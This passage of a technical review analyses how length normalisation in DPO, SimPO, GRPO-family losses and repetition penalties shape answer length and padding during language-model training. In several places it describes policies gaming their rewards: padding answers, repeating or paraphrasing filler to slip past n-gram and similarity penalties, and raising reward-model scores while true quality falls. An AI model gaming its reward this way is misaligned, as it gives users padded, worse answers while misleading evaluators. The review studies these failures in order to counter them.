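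Removing the division from SimPO shows the division's effect more directly. The length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral instruct, and the policies wrote long, repetitive passages. The average answer grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters on Mistral base. On Mistral instruct, it shrank slightly on AlpacaEval 2 but grew from 539 to 679 tokens on Arena-Hard.

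Adding the same division to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral base, almost matching SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since the pairs for the base model had a strong length bias, while chosen and rejected answers for the instruct model had similar lengths. That fits the formula, because dividing by length changes little about how two answers compare when their lengths are similar.

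Better labels narrowed the gap between methods. When Meng and colleagues labelled the Llama 3 Instruct data with a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter (1,777 characters against 2,000), which helped it reach a length-controlled win rate of 53.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO.

After one round of training on answers from Llama 3 instruct, REFA reached a length-controlled rate of 49.7%, which Gupta and colleagues compare with 44.7% for SimPO. But that SimPO figure comes from the weaker labels, and SimPO with the stronger labels did better than REFA. With the base models, where both methods used the same data source, REFA led by 25.6% to 22.0% on Llama and by 22.8% to 21.5% on Mistral. The remedy for early stopping may account for only part of that lead, because REFA also learns from sets of answers instead of single pairs.

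Ahrabian and colleagues tried a wide range of settings with Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on prompts about safety and helpfulness. They scored the answers with a separate reward model and compared the best run of each method.

| Method | Average tokens | Change in score from DPO | Change in KL divergence from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 119.8 | – | – |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15.9% fewer | +0.3% | −26.0% |
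| SimPO | 22.9% fewer | +2.7% | −20.7% |

Here both normalised methods shortened answers without lowering scores. They were also less sensitive to settings than DPO, whose performance dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run. With poorer settings the normalised methods shortened answers less, and among the top quarter of runs, length-normalised DPO produced more very long answers than DPO did.

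*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers an alternative to division for DPO. It changes how the loss calculates likelihood, to separate the preference for verbosity from other preferences, and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter with better performance.

A model can score well on chat tests but get worse at other tasks. The Llama 3 SimPO model that Meng and colleagues released scored 57.4% on a test of school mathematics, down from 78.5% before training. Halving the learning rate kept the score at 77.0%, but reduced the chat win rate from 53.7% to 44.6%. Length normalisation probably did not cause the drop in mathematics, because DPO caused a similar one in their earlier runs. Their Gemma 2 model did not get worse at mathematics.

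### Comparisons and models since then

Newer comparisons give mixed results on whether averaging helps. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores across eight kinds of task. With Llama-3.2-3B, SimPO scored 6.62 and DPO 6.45. With SmolLM-3B, SimPO scored 4.59 and DPO 4.70, both below the untrained model's 4.84.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), length-normalised DPO scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO on the original AlpacaEval with all three models: Mistral (93.0% against 94.7%), Llama 3.1 (91.3% against 91.7%) and OLMo (78.4% against 79.6%). That version does not control for length, so it may favour longer answers. Adding a regularisation term raised the length-normalised method's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

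*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats length normalisation as a way to stabilise training rather than improve quality. Its method, RMiPO, beat DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 even without length normalisation.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which gives some tokens more weight than others, found that adding length normalisation significantly reduced scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper attributes this to the division effectively lowering β. If so, the experiment partly tested weaker regularisation, and a larger β might have prevented some of the drop.

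Despite the mixed results, several open models use a normalised objective. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall, and the released 8B and 70B models use it. *When Data is the Algorithm* follows that recipe for eight open models, although it remarks that DPO already normalises for length. The Limite model, from November 2026, also uses length-normalised DPO, with β = 5.

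*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B partly on 447 pairs about style. It used length normalisation because the policy could otherwise have satisfied the loss on those pairs through length alone. Other pairs differed only in the name of the software tool that the model called, so their lengths already matched and there was no length bias to remove.

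## How does averaging the training loss over tokens change answer length?

Algorithms such as GRPO also divide by length in the training loss, which can change how long answers become even if the reward ignores length.

For a group of G answers to one prompt, GRPO maximises

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min(wᵢₜAᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

usually minus a KL penalty. Here Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The importance ratio wᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Clipping stops the update from pushing this ratio far from 1. At the first update every ratio equals 1, so each token's log-probability gets a weight of Aᵢ / Lᵢ, apart from the common factor 1/G.

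Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the weight GRPO gives each token depends on the answer's length. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. GRPO therefore discourages long bad answers less per token. With an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001, so it encourages short good answers more.

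The rule may still look fair, because each answer's weights add up to its advantage whatever its length. To check this, we can compare it with the gradient of the average reward, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*:

average of [r(x, y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

The proof uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π and the fact that an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and it doesn't divide by length. Using Aᵢ / Lᵢ in place of the reward therefore trains the policy as if each answer's reward were its advantage divided by its length. When a wrong answer has a negative advantage, dividing by a greater length brings it closer to zero, so the answer is penalised less for being wrong if it is longer.

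Suppose half of the wrong answers stop at token 100 and the other half run on to token 1,000. The decision to stop gets a weight of −0.01 and the decision to continue −0.001, so the update makes continuing more likely.

These effects need not lengthen the average answer. By the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, the initial change in average length is proportional to

Cov(L, A/L) = average of A − (average of L) × (average of A/L).

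The average advantage is zero. If advantage is unrelated to length, advantage divided by length also averages zero, so correct answers shorten as much as wrong ones lengthen. The average length can change if either correct or wrong answers dominate the update. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO tends to favour shorter answers when it trains only on correct ones, and longer answers when it trains only on wrong ones.

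### A constant divisor or a shared one

To fix this, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which replaces Lᵢ with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Every token's weight is then proportional to its answer's advantage. Dr. GRPO also omits dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

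"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared the two losses by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew under both losses as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks. This fits the formula, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation of rewards as well as the division by length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

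Dividing the loss by answer length also affects PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues write the PPO objective as a sum over tokens, but all five open-source implementations they examined divided the loss by the length of the answer. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of the same size, so the divisor is constant. Some of the growth in answer length in earlier chat experiments with PPO may therefore have come from this division.

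*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so two answers with the same advantage get the same weight per token, whatever their length. Its developers had noticed that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition. Averaging per answer penalised these too weakly and also limited what the policy could learn from good long answers.

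In experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, averaging the loss over tokens raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition only from 41% to 42%. It was one of several changes that together raised accuracy from 30% to 50%. The researchers valued it mainly for more stable training and what they considered healthier growth in length.

Neither divisor acts as a length penalty. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's divisor. The model's answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 19.5%. The best policy trained with a length penalty reached 24.7% with answers averaging about 6,600 tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B, however, the unpenalised policy matched or slightly beat the penalised ones.

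### Clipping whole answers

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, designed GSPO to make training more stable, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. GSPO uses a single importance ratio for the whole answer:

sᵢ = [π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x)]^(1/Lᵢ),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers. Here length normalisation divides the logarithm of the probability ratio. If every token's log-ratio is 0.001, the undivided ratio is 1.11 for 100 tokens and 2.72 for 1,000, but the normalised ratio is 1.001 for both. One clipping range can therefore serve answers of all lengths.

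GSPO maximises the average of min(sᵢAᵢ, clip(sᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) over the group. Differentiating sᵢ introduces a factor of 1/Lᵢ, even though the formula has no separate division by length. Each token therefore gets a weight of sᵢAᵢ / Lᵢ, which is almost the same as in GRPO because sᵢ stays close to 1.

The larger difference is that GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Zheng and colleagues found that it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports experiments in which GSPO learned about as well without its importance ratio, which suggests that clipping accounts for most of its benefit. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, builds on GSPO.

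Clipping can also remove more wrong answers than right ones from the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, note that this happens when developers let the ratio rise further than it can fall, as they often do. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones. When they tested the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and changed only the loss, answers grew longer under GRPO but shorter under GSPO.

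Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term in the GSPO objective by the answer's length, Lᵢ, which cancels the division by length in the gradient. They compared the two losses on two text models, using about 17,000 maths problems and eight answers per prompt. The reward combined scores for correctness and format with a penalty for answers near the maximum length.

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO → LUSPO | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
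|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 → 3,940 | 11.8% → 14.7% | 11.2% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 → 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% | 59.2% → 76.3% |

Answers became 51% longer with the first model and 63% longer with the second. Liu, Yin and colleagues treat longer answers as a sign of better reasoning, and the gains in accuracy suggest that at least some of the extra text was useful. The researchers did not compare answers at equal length, so it is unclear how much of the extra text was needed. They also did not compare LUSPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the same division more directly.

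The vision-language model averaged 45.6% on six benchmarks with LUSPO, 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO, although GRPO beat LUSPO on two of the six. Answer length also depended on the training data. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems, GSPO's answers no longer collapsed in length, even though the loss was the same.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Equal weights per token also have a drawback, because they can give right and wrong answers unequal total weight. Suppose a group has eight right answers of 500 tokens and eight wrong ones of 1,000, with advantages of +1 and −1. Per-answer averaging gives each side half the total weight, but under DAPO's divisor the wrong answers carry two thirds of it because they contain two thirds of the tokens. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this imbalance sign-length coupling in *Balanced Aggregation*.

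Their alternative averages over tokens separately for the k right answers and the G − k wrong ones:

J = (k/G) × (token average for right answers) + ((G − k)/G) × (token average for wrong answers).

In the example, each side again gets half the weight, but a token in a long wrong answer has the same weight as a token in a short one.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt and 500 training steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could write up to 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B up to 8,192. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks at the end of training.

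| Model and training data | Per-answer averaging | DAPO's divisor | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Balanced Aggregation finished first in three of the four settings, but by more than half a point in only one. Its peak accuracy during training was the highest in two settings. Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that DAPO's divisor suits groups whose answers vary widely in length, while per-answer averaging suits groups in which wrong answers are much longer than right ones. These results concern accuracy and stability, so they do not show which rule produces less padding. *λ-GRPO* (2025) replaces these fixed weightings with token weights learned during training.

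### The dispute over per-answer averaging

In the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends the averaging that Liu, Chen and colleagues blame, advising readers to average the loss within each answer first and then across answers if answers grow while accuracy stays flat. He argues that averaging over all tokens gives long answers more influence, and that the penalty for a long wrong answer is spread thinly over many tokens.

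A worked example can test both arguments. It starts with 16 answers of 100 tokens each. Eight are right, with a reward of 1, and eight are wrong, with a reward of −1, so the advantages are also 1 and −1. One wrong answer then grows to 1,000 tokens. The table compares the weights on that answer before and after it grows, ignoring clipping.

| Rule | Weight per token | Total weight of the answer |
|---|---|---|
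| GRPO and GSPO | 10% | unchanged |
| Balanced Aggregation | 47% | 4.7 times |
| DAPO | 64% | 6.4 times |
| Dr. GRPO and LUSPO | 100% | 10 times |

Verma is right that long answers gain influence when all tokens count equally. But the thin spreading of a penalty across a long answer's tokens comes from per-answer averaging, which gives each token a tenth of the weight when the answer is ten times as long. DAPO and Balanced Aggregation retain a weaker form of this bias because a longer answer increases a divisor that it shares with other answers.

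The formulas support Liu, Chen and colleagues, because the weight per token determines whether the update favours stopping or continuing. A larger total weight doesn't create a similar preference for length. In the derivation by Shen, Luo and colleagues, the gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own choices. Extra tokens therefore add noise, which can make training less stable, but they don't consistently push the policy towards longer answers.

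In an earlier chapter, Verma explains the argument for Dr. GRPO correctly and recommends it for the same symptom. He acknowledges that the two chapters may seem contradictory, and says this is because papers and libraries use "token-level loss" to mean different things. His advice to check what the code does is good, but it does not fix the argument about thin penalties. He describes two runs that differ only in averaging, one drifting towards concise answers and the other towards rambling, but gives no lengths or accuracies.

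Per-answer averaging can lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the balance of good and bad ones. It can shorten them when good answers dominate the update, as in the GSPO runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, offer another explanation for growing answers. They attribute the growth to GRPO giving every token the same advantage while also dividing the loss by answer length. But when the reward depends only on the whole answer, the gradient of the average reward also gives every token the same credit. Uniform credit alone therefore cannot create a preference for length, though dividing by length can.

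### Chat training with a learned reward

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics with checkable answers. The weights do not depend on where the advantages come from, however, so dividing by length introduces the same bias in chat training. These losses have also reached open-ended tasks. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on writing without checkable answers, includes DAPO's loss in its technical background.

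A reward model may trigger the length bias more often than a checker does. When a checker marks every answer to a mathematics problem as right, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. A reward model gives nearly every answer a different score, so some fall below the group's average even if all are good. Dividing the loss by answer length then favours the longer of two answers that are equally far below average.

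Before any division, the three replies about stale bread have advantages of −0.47 for A (concise), −0.07 for B (padded) and +0.53 for C (more useful). With a constant divisor, B's lead over A is 40% as large as C's lead over A. Dividing each advantage by the reply's length instead raises this to 59%, which strengthens the relative preference for padding.

Dr. GRPO's constant divisor removes the length bias in the loss, but not any length bias in the reward. If longer answers consistently have higher advantages, the covariance formula predicts that answers will grow with either divisor. Chat experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the reward can be the main cause of this growth, since changing the reward alone roughly halved the length of their 8B policy's answers under GRPO.

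## Can repetition penalties catch padding?

The defences described so far act on an answer's length. A repetition penalty instead lowers a score only where text repeats. In the bread example, the padded reply B repeats its advice in a closing summary, so the penalty might lower B's score without affecting reply C, which is just as long but more useful.

Of the two kinds of repetition penalty introduced earlier, only the one in the training reward can teach the policy to repeat less. The other is applied when a finished model generates text, so it changes neither the reward nor the model's weights.

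### Penalties at generation time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Generation-time penalties adjust the logits before the software picks a token. The standard repetition penalty, introduced by Keskar and colleagues in 2019, lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared and applies the same setting whether the token appeared once or fifty times. The frequency penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier appearance.

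Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested the repetition and frequency penalties on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, with science questions and competition mathematics. With the repetition penalty, up to about 4% of answers still got stuck in loops at low temperatures, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token. A much stronger setting stops the model from using spaces and full stops properly. The frequency penalty did worse, because reasoning models write thousands of tokens. At 0.3 points per appearance, a full stop that has occurred 100 times loses 30 points, which divides its odds by about ten trillion. The model then repeats some other token until the penalty makes that one too unlikely as well, and moves on to the next.

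Their own method, the LZ penalty, borrows from file compression. Lempel–Ziv compressors replace a passage that occurred earlier with a short pointer to it. The penalty simulates such a compressor on the recent text and works out how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed version:

new logit = logit + α × (extra bits).

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token absent from the last 512 gets about 17 bits, one that last appeared δ tokens ago gets log₂ δ bits, and one that continues a long copied passage gets about −1 bit. At α = 0.15, the setting Ginart and colleagues chose, a new token gains 2.7 points relative to one that continues the copy, so its relative odds rise about 15-fold. Full stops remain usable because the penalty doesn't add up repeats over the whole answer. Loops fell to effectively zero without any loss on the benchmarks, and generation slowed by at most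 0.55%.

Chat padding rarely looks like these loops, though. The automatic check in this study searched for strings that occurred at least 20 times, whereas a closing summary repeats each point only once. Ginart and colleagues also observe that recent leading chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty. A token-level penalty would probably make the model reword its summary rather than drop it, because the penalty makes the same words less likely without making summarising less likely. The penalty also leaves the reward unchanged, so a policy still in training would keep learning that summaries increase its reward.

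### Counting repeated phrases in the reward

A penalty in the training reward can change that lesson. Most versions count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, use the form

r′ = r − w × (tokens in repeated n-grams / all tokens),

where r is the reward before the deduction and w is a weight.

If half of reply B's tokens lie in repeated 3-grams, a penalty weight of 1 lowers B's score from 2.4 to 1.9, just below A's 2.0. If C repeats no phrases, it stays at 3.0, and the three replies are in the right order. But if B paraphrases its advice in the summary, it contains no repeated 3-grams, stays at 2.4 and ranks above A. A policy in training samples many versions of an answer, and the version with reworded filler scores half a point higher than the version with copied filler. The policy therefore learns to paraphrase its padding as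 well as to drop it.

Other studies use the share of n-grams that are duplicates:

repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams).

The two measures can differ widely. In the eight words "keep the loaf wrapped keep the loaf wrapped", every word belongs to a 3-gram that occurs twice, so the first measure gives 100% if it counts both copies. The text has six 3-grams, four of them distinct, so the second measure gives 33%. A weight or threshold that suits one measure may be far too strong or too weak for the other.

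As with a length penalty, the weight has to suit the scale of the scores. The first formula deducts at most w. A weight of 1 would therefore have little effect with a reward model whose scores typically differ by ten points, but it can cancel the whole reward from a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer.

### Collapse prevented, accuracy lost

HAPO includes an example of a repetition penalty that was too strong. The method trains a model on mathematics problems with an added length reward, which favours correct answers shorter than the model's previous shortest correct answer to the same problem. One experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also used the 3-gram penalty, with a weight of 1.

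| Benchmark | HAPO | HAPO with 3-gram penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.1%, 661 tokens | 73.6%, 404 tokens |
| MATH500 (intermediate) | 81.1%, 2,978 tokens | 73.1%, 2,782 tokens |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 26.6%, 8,171 tokens | 17.7%, 6,996 tokens |

Accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9 points. The 8-point drop was on MATH500, where answers became only 7% shorter. Huang, Zhang and Cardie suspect that the penalty was too strong and suggest using longer n-grams or a smaller weight.

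The reward formula supports their suspicion. Without the repetition penalty, HAPO's settings guarantee that a correct answer scores at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0. With the penalty, a long correct answer that would otherwise score 0.3 drops below zero once more than 30% of its tokens lie in repeated 3-grams. A short wrong answer without repetition then scores higher. Mathematical working constantly repeats short phrases and expressions, so correct solutions could easily exceed 30%.

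In other experiments, training failed without a repetition penalty. *AdaThink-Med* (2025), which trains models to adapt the length of their medical reasoning, reports that Llama-3.1-8B fell into loops and filled its budget of 1,024 tokens, with an average accuracy of 13.3% on six benchmarks. With an n-gram penalty in the reward, accuracy was 55.6% and answers averaged 64 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy was 56.7% and answers averaged 410 tokens. Models from the Qwen2.5 family did not need the penalty, so the risk of collapse depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

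Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained the medical model Gazal-R1 from Qwen3 32B with a length reward that favoured short correct answers and long wrong ones. The policy began repeating phrases, which increased this reward. They then added a 3-gram penalty that applies only when the share of duplicates exceeds a threshold, and they expected it to ensure that any extra length would be new and meaningful. However, such a penalty can miss padding that keeps the share of duplicates below the threshold.

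A 3-gram count can check only whether the wording is new. Around step 526 of training, with the penalty in place, the policy started adding meaningless phrases and filler, and put nearly every word in bold. It later recovered, which Adly and colleagues credit to the combination of rewards and continued training. They did not train a version without the repetition penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

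Repetition can also fall without an explicit penalty. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction in two ways. One used a fixed rubric and an absolute score. The other had a frozen copy of the model compare pairs of stories on individual criteria, and added a new criterion every 100 steps. The n-gram repetition score rose from 11.5 in the starting model to 13.6 with the fixed rubric, but fell to 7.5 with the changing one. Human judges preferred stories from the model trained on the changing rubric to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

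These figures suggest that repetition can result from a reward that is easy to exploit, and that a better reward may remove the cause. The policy trained on the fixed rubric also inserted stray symbols and non-English tokens into some stories. An n-gram penalty would not have fixed this, because it does not penalise a string that occurs only once.

### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Good answers also repeat phrases. A program may contain the same loop header five times, and the items in a list often share their opening words. A technical term such as "acute myocardial infarction" is itself a 3-gram, so a careful medical answer is penalised for using it consistently. Replacing the term with loose synonyms would avoid the penalty but make the answer worse.

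The sourdough question from earlier is a typical case of necessary repetition, since full instructions span a week and most days call for discarding some of the starter and feeding the rest with flour and water. The full version scored 1.2 points higher than a rough outline. If 60% of the full version's tokens lie in repeated 3-grams and the outline has none, a penalty weight above 2 puts the outline first. In the bread question, a weight above 0.8 moves B below A, assuming B copies its filler. Any weight between 0.8 and 2 therefore works for both questions, whereas no single length penalty did. The range would shrink or vanish for a task with more necessary repetition, such as a table of nearly identical entries.

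Longer n-grams reduce the problem, because a repeated eight-word sequence is less likely to be a coincidence or a technical term. They also make the penalty easier to evade, since changing one word in eight breaks every match. A threshold, as in Gazal-R1, exempts ordinary amounts of repetition but lets the policy pad up to the limit without penalty.

A repetition penalty could also leave some kinds of text out of the count. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) does this to measure redundancy in model answers, although it does not use the result as a penalty. Its repeat score excludes code blocks and mathematical formulas, and is the larger of the duplicate shares for 2-grams and 3-grams. If developers used this score in a reward, it would not penalise legitimate repetition in code, but it would also miss padding there. The YapBench tests found that some chat models print the same code twice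 when a user asks for one line, and this score would not count the second copy.

Sometimes the user asks for repetition. Ginart and colleagues give the example of a request to write the letter "a" 100 times, where they expect their generation-time penalty to do harm. An n-gram count in the reward has the same weakness, because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

### Penalising repeated meaning

A repetition penalty has to compare meanings to catch paraphrased filler. An embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The penalty can then lower the reward for each sentence whose list is very similar to that of an earlier sentence.

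Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, needed such a penalty for FaithRL, a method for training small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied text. When the final answer is correct, a process reward model gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not. A policy can therefore gain reward by padding its reasoning with supported sentences that contribute nothing to the answer.

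The obvious way to discourage padding is to penalise each sentence for every earlier sentence that resembles it. Nie and colleagues rejected this because related but useful steps would receive larger and larger penalties as the reasoning grew. If ten sentences about one paragraph all resemble each other, the tenth receives a penalty for nine matches even if it contains the decisive step.

Their information-gain penalty compares each sentence only with the earlier sentence most similar to it, called its anchor. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the process reward model accepts the sentence, the method treats the sentence as redundant and deducts

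0.2 × (number of redundant sentences so far with the same anchor).

This deduction cannot take the reward below zero. By the formula, the first restatement of an anchor earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second earns 0.6, and the fifth and later ones earn nothing. A single restatement therefore still earns most of the reward for a useful sentence.

A policy could also keep the count low by gradually changing how it words a point. Suppose sentence 5 restates sentence 2, and sentence 9 restates the same point in words closer to those of sentence 5. The anchor of sentence 9 is then sentence 5, so its count starts again at one, and the policy would receive only the smallest penalty for each restatement.

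FaithRL also includes an n-gram penalty, which applies when the share of duplicate n-grams exceeds a threshold. To measure each part's contribution, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with one part removed at a time. The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets. Answer accuracy is an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and faithfulness is the share of answers that a language-model judge rated as supported by the text.

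| Version | Answer accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FaithRL | 62.3 | 79.8% |
| Without the information-gain penalty | 61.1 | 77.9% |
| Without the n-gram penalty | 54.7 | 74.1% |

The simple n-gram penalty mattered much more than the information-gain penalty. Without the n-gram penalty, the model tended to fall into loops, as Llama had in the *AdaThink-Med* experiment. The information-gain penalty added about one point of accuracy. Removing it lowered faithfulness on TriviaQA from 75.0% to 70.5%, but raised faithfulness slightly on SQuAD, from 84.2% to 84.9%.

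The contrast with HAPO may arise because the threshold exempts ordinary repetition, though neither study tested this. Nie and colleagues caution that their results don't establish whether the method works for dialogue or long-form writing, where padding is a larger concern.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would catch only some padding. It should flag B's closing summary, whatever its wording. B's introduction restates the user's question, so the measure would miss it unless the comparison included the prompt. It would also miss the unrequested facts about Jupiter in the earlier example, because each is new.

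### Asking a language model to find the padding

A language model can judge whether text is redundant in context, which a formula can't do. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) applies this idea narrowly. It instructs a process reward model to flag reasoning that goes in circles, and deducts 0.3 if the policy loops without reaching the exact answer. The penalty doesn't apply if the policy loops and still gets the right answer, so it discourages getting stuck but doesn't deter padding in correct solutions.

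Baldo and colleagues go much further with a method they call Dynalize. Instead of fixing the list of faults in advance, they let a language model write new penalties while training is under way. The reward at training step t is

r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × (number of active penalties that answer y triggers),

where r is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5.

Every five training steps, a large model called the proposer reads 32 recent answers with their scores. The input marks the answers that scored above the average for their prompt, because training will reinforce those. The proposer looks for bad habits among them and describes one as a rule that a smaller model, the judge, can check on a single reply. A rule needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second check rejects it if it overlaps with an existing rule. The judge then tests every new answer against all active rules. The system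 retires a rule when the policy no longer triggers it.

If the rules covered restated questions and closing summaries, reply B would trigger two of them and fall from 2.4 to 1.4, well below A. Paraphrasing would not avoid the penalties, because the judge checks for the habit rather than particular words. A rule against unrequested explanations might also penalise reply C for explaining why refrigerators make bread stale, lowering its score from 3.0 to 2.5. If C triggered a second such rule, it would be level with A.

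### What Dynalize changed

Baldo and colleagues tested the method on clinical counselling and creative writing, starting from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and training for 200 steps. The counselling reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the writing one from readers' preferences between stories. They measured quality with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling (scored from 1 to 6) and EQ-Bench Creative Writing (scored from 0 to 100). The late averages cover checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

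| Task and measure | Reward model only | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling: late average | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling: late reward-model score | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Writing: best benchmark score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing: late average | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Writing: late reward-model score | 12.19 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. Dynalize ended with a lower reward-model score and a higher benchmark score in both tasks. Its average benchmark score late in training exceeded that of the best checkpoint from ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it.

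About half of the late counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrases. The score on that criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66. A large gain there is unsurprising because the criterion is close to what the penalties target, but the other four criteria also improved, by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which might have favoured Dynalize. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the counselling conversations again, and both gave Dynalize at least as large a lead as GLM 5.2 had. The writing scores come from GLM 5.2 alone.

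Much of what the proposer found in counselling was padding. Its 20 rules include bans on restating the client's words for three or more sentences before asking a question, explaining the science behind a simple exercise, and repeatedly reassuring the client that an exercise need not go perfectly. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties broke at least one rule. Its average reply broke more than four, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize.

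In one test conversation, a client said that irritation had taken over before they had time to pause. The policy trained on the reward model alone recapped the client's week, praised them for noticing the triggers and offered three techniques to choose from. The Dynalize policy acknowledged the remark and asked what the moment had been like.

Some of the habits show why counting repeated phrases within an answer isn't enough. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". If each reply uses the word only once, an n-gram penalty applied to single answers misses the repetition. With Dynalize, the "Okay" habit also spread until a rule covered it, and then declined.

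### Why the length rules had to return

Excessive length was hard to suppress in creative writing. At step 25, the proposer added a rule against it, targeting stories of well over 2,000 words with extra scenes and epilogues. At step 30, it added another against long stories that repeat the same plot pattern. It had to reintroduce the first rule at step 45, this time describing stories of more than 2,500 words with repeated endings. Rules against drawn-out sentimental epilogues and chains of padded revelations followed at steps 50 and 180.

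Such returns are likely because the system retires a penalty once the policy stops triggering it. The reward model hasn't changed, so if it still favours long stories, training can bring them back until the proposer detects them again. A permanent rule against length would avoid this cycle, but it would also keep penalising stories that need to be long.

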